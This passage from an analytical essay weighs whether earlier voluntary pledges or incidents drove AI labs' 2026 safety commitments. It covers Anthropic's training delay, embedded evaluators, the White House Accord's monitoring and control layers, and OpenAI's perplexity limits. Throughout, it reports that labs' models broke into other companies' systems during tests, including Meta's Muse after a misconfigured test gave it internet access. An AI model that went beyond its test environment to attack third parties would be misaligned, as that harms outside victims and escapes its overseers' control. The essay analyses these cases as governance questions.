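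The breach had come two months earlier, but Amodei's concern about speed was older. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June. Five days later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. In June, however, Anthropic stopped short of slowing down alone, whereas in September it promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. The breach and OpenAI's first pauses came between the two statements, and either could have made Anthropic readier to act alone. (Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so the company may not have become much bolder.)

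Employees may also have influenced the new commitments. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic only days before the essay appeared. Joe Benton, who had left one of the company's safety teams, wrote that week that he wanted to hold AI companies to account. He said many safety researchers felt their employers were trapped, because a less scrupulous company would replace a careful one that stopped, but carrying on might help cause enormous harm. Amodei could hardly have developed his whole plan in a few days in response to these departures, but they gave him a reason to announce something the remaining staff would value.

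This could be an indirect effect of earlier promises. If responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei says, Anthropic's promises brought in people who were more likely than most to object when it fell short. Their objections would then be part of the ratchet, much as the budget specialists in Tilcsik's government agency turned a procedure adopted for show into a real one. Confirming this would require knowing why people like Benton joined and whether their complaints changed any decisions.

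OpenAI's matching promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's voluntary commitment leading to another's. It took the same form as Anthropic's and followed soon after. But OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the breach, and that month it also promised to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". It might well have admitted outsiders in some form without Amodei's promise, which probably determined the form and the timing.

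### The Accord and its deadlines

Each company that signed the Accord on 29 September agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main clauses:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
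2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The signatories also agreed to meet and establish common standards. But as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, the Accord contained no deadlines, penalties or certification system, and it put no federal agency in charge of compliance. It was also more tentative about legal rules than the White House pledges of 2023, which the companies had said would last until regulation arrived. In 2026 they agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops.

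The break-ins almost certainly helped produce the clause about hacking. Infosecurity Magazine connects the clause to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Google had reported its own cases 11 days before the signing. None of the eight pledges of 2023 specifically addressed a company's own model attacking third parties during a test.

The other clauses build on earlier commitments. OpenAI's framework already gave a board committee oversight of safety decisions, and Anthropic had promised some outside reviews. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had promised 17 days earlier. An auditor who visits occasionally would be a weaker check than an embedded evaluator, so if the Accord drew on his promise, it adopted a weaker version.

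All six companies signed the Accord, on identical terms, because the White House invited them to. Earlier promises can't explain why they all signed, since the group included both Anthropic, which had the best grade on the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI, which had an F. President Trump did not want a strict law, but a large company finds it hard to refuse an invitation from the president, and signing gave each company a response to people who did want a strict law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed the Accord as a reason for people to have more confidence in the labs.

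On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again and agreed on some dates. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives most of them. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes a longer passage of the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
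| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls, including controls to stop models entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The Accord's technical controls, the part most closely related to the summer's break-ins, have the weakest deadline. By the end of December a company has to announce when it will introduce them, but it could choose a distant date. The deadline for hiring an auditor is firmer, because a company has either hired one or not. But as Business Standard pointed out, the Accord specifies no common method of testing, so a company could meet that deadline by hiring someone to do very little.

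These dates follow directly from the Accord, an earlier voluntary promise, and a company that misses one will find it harder to claim that it is still making progress. But by the refusal test, the dates are close to a plan. The companies had already promised in September to work with an auditor, and nothing suggests that they would have refused a December deadline if someone had asked for one.

Politics may explain why the dates came when they did. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicted renewed efforts to pass AI safety rules. The new Congress meets in early January, between the two deadlines, and both the administration and the companies would benefit if self-regulation looked serious by then. There had also been alarm over possible AI advances in breaking encryption, though the White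 House said at the December meeting that recent discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Either the politics or the alarm could have hurried the companies, but a meeting to discuss how to carry out an agreement would naturally produce some dates.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks and barring each new frontier model from capability research for 14 days. Tech Trenches reports that the company was also holding back some newer models from general release until it could detect misuse better.

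Besides delaying the model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. The company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If this is true, Anthropic was not reacting to a new incident it had kept secret. But the summer's break-ins could still have changed what the company considered an acceptable standard. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* mentions the denial alongside the cases that four companies, including Anthropic, had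 reported since July.

The October prospectus already mentioned the delay, so Anthropic must have made its decision before METR published its estimate of faster progress on 5 November, before the elections, before the rumours about encryption that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and before the protest outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November. None of these events can have caused the delay, but METR had been working inside the company for weeks, so Anthropic may have known roughly what METR would find.

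No promise then in force clearly required the delay. If Anthropic's account of the delay is accurate, the company made a substantial sacrifice nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. This is some evidence against the idea that written commitments cause such sacrifices. The old policy could still have influenced the decision through the people it attracted and the teams it created, but the same evidence would fit a company whose leaders had always intended to be careful, with or without a promise.

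OpenAI may have made Anthropic's delay easier by pausing training in September and then shelving a model, since Anthropic then had less to lose by waiting than it would have had in the spring. In Tarn's case, too, a company gained less from dropping a safeguard when its competitors were holding back. But Anthropic had not made its delay depend on OpenAI's actions, and it had withheld Mythos from February to June, before the Hugging Face breach.

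The 14-day wait is more closely tied to an earlier commitment. Twenty days before announcing the wait, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the wait addresses the same danger. The threshold gave Anthropic and METR a definition to argue about, which may have made the problem harder to ignore. But the policy did not prescribe a wait, and the acceleration would have worried the company even without a threshold.

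Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic's trial. He hopes to formalise this and the company's other first steps over time. If Congress passed such a law and drew on Anthropic's experience, a voluntary commitment would have helped to produce a deeper one. But this case would not pass the refusal test, because Anthropic asked for the stricter rule on the day it announced the trial.

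### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and it announced the delay 11 days later. The shares, already up about 7 per cent that morning, closed 15.9 per cent higher at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day and tend to buy near the close, which could explain why the early gain more than doubled, so the rise may not show that the delay was good for business.

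The share price is also weak evidence about motive, because Anthropic had made its decision before anyone could trade the stock. In October the company described the delay to investors as a possible risk, and in November Amodei described it to the public as an example of responsibility. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the second was more flattering, and it came while former employees and safety campaigners were criticizing the company.

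Anthropic also benefits directly from the work done during the delay. Better security protects the weights and research methods that give the company its lead, whether or not it makes the public safer. Like the members of Responsible Care that had fewer accidents but more pollution, Anthropic has an obvious reason to do the security work well. The company gains less from a two-week ban on using its best model for research.

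In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about whether the company's record shows restraint. Amodei listed decisions that had lost it money, such as strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that anyone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his choices. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can slow one training run while investing in faster development later.

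### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made its own proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. OpenAI wants to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and it wants companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Engineers in nuclear power and some other industries call a documented argument of this kind a safety case. At the first threshold, the safety case OpenAI proposes would mainly address whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

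The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a common limit would be a floor, and a company could not train a model that went below it until it had met the safety requirement.

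But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay above the perplexity floor and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Pachocki, who first suggested common limits on 22 November, did not say where the first limit should be.

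Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but his plan gives governments much more power than OpenAI's does. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between labs and has not said what would happen to a company that broke it.

The 2026 proposal is in some ways weaker than one OpenAI made three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. An international authority could inspect systems and require audits, and companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it might later impose. The 2026 proposal is more specific, because OpenAI has chosen a measure and published its own results, but it leaves out the inspector. OpenAI already had the idea of a limit in 2023,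 so the idea did not come from the breach or any later promise.

By then OpenAI had slowed down on its own, and it cites its September pause as a reason for wanting shared standards. A company that has slowed down alone wants its rivals to accept the same restriction. Voluntary restraint could grow this way, since each sacrifice would give a company a stronger interest in rules for everyone. So far, though, this has produced only a proposal, which doesn't require other companies to do anything.

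### Google and Meta as comparisons

Google also had a model that broke into other companies, and its earlier promises were similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If such promises were enough to make a company slow down after an incident, Google should have behaved much as OpenAI did.

AI development seems to have continued at a fast pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan report critical of Amodei's plan. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was already seeing "early signs" of AI improving itself, the development that worried Amodei and Pachocki most.

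However, these releases don't prove that Google was less careful. Anthropic kept releasing models too, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and delayed only the training of a later one. Google may have postponed work without announcing it. Google's incident was also easier to ignore. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. The public heard about it four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* made enquiries, whereas OpenAI's victim detected the intrusion itself. An incident probably changes a company's behaviour more when it is dramatic and outsiders find out quickly.

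Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it access to the internet. Like Google, Meta signed the Accord and accepted the December dates. The auditor that the Accord requires is the closest either company comes to the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's earlier framework was weaker than Google's, so a company evidently doesn't need a strong framework to accept an auditor when the White House and all its main competitors want one.

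### How much of this earlier promises can explain

| New obligation | Earlier promise it builds on | Other likely causes | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's controls on developing Astra | Its rule for Critical models | The Hugging Face breach | Weeks of delay and extra computing |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside reviews and testing | The breach, resignations and, for OpenAI, Anthropic's example | Some risk to trade secrets |
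| Halting GPT-6.1 Astra | None that clearly required it | The model's behaviour and researchers' concerns | A product launch |
| The White House Accord | Some signatories' audits and board oversight | The break-ins and the White House | Little for companies already doing these things |
| Dates for the Accord | The Accord | The White House and the elections | Less freedom to put things off |
| Anthropic's training delay | None that clearly required it | The break-ins, rivals' pauses and the need to protect its weights | At least six weeks |
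| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its threshold for automated research | Faster AI progress | Two weeks' capability research with each new frontier model |

The case that earlier promises led to new commitments is strongest for the controls on Astra and the dates for the Accord. In both cases, the companies did something that followed from an existing text. The case is nearly as strong for OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, but the earlier promise there was a competitor's. These effects are real, though two of them required only small sacrifices, and the controls on Astra carried out an existing obligation more than they created a deeper one.

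Incidents explain OpenAI's two-week pause, its wider monitoring and the Accord's clause on hacking better than earlier pledges do. A company that had made no pledges would have had much the same reasons to act. Employees probably did the most to halt GPT-6.1 Astra, and the White House probably did the most to get companies as different as Anthropic and xAI to sign the same document.

Anthropic's training delay can't be attributed with any confidence to either pledges or incidents. The company might have delayed because of habits it formed under the old policy, because of what it learned that summer, or because it needed time to secure its systems before a valuable training run. Even its leaders may not know how much each reason mattered. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety and security are not good enough by January, and his decision then will provide some further evidence.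 An extension would be stronger evidence if no new break-in had occurred and Google was still releasing models.
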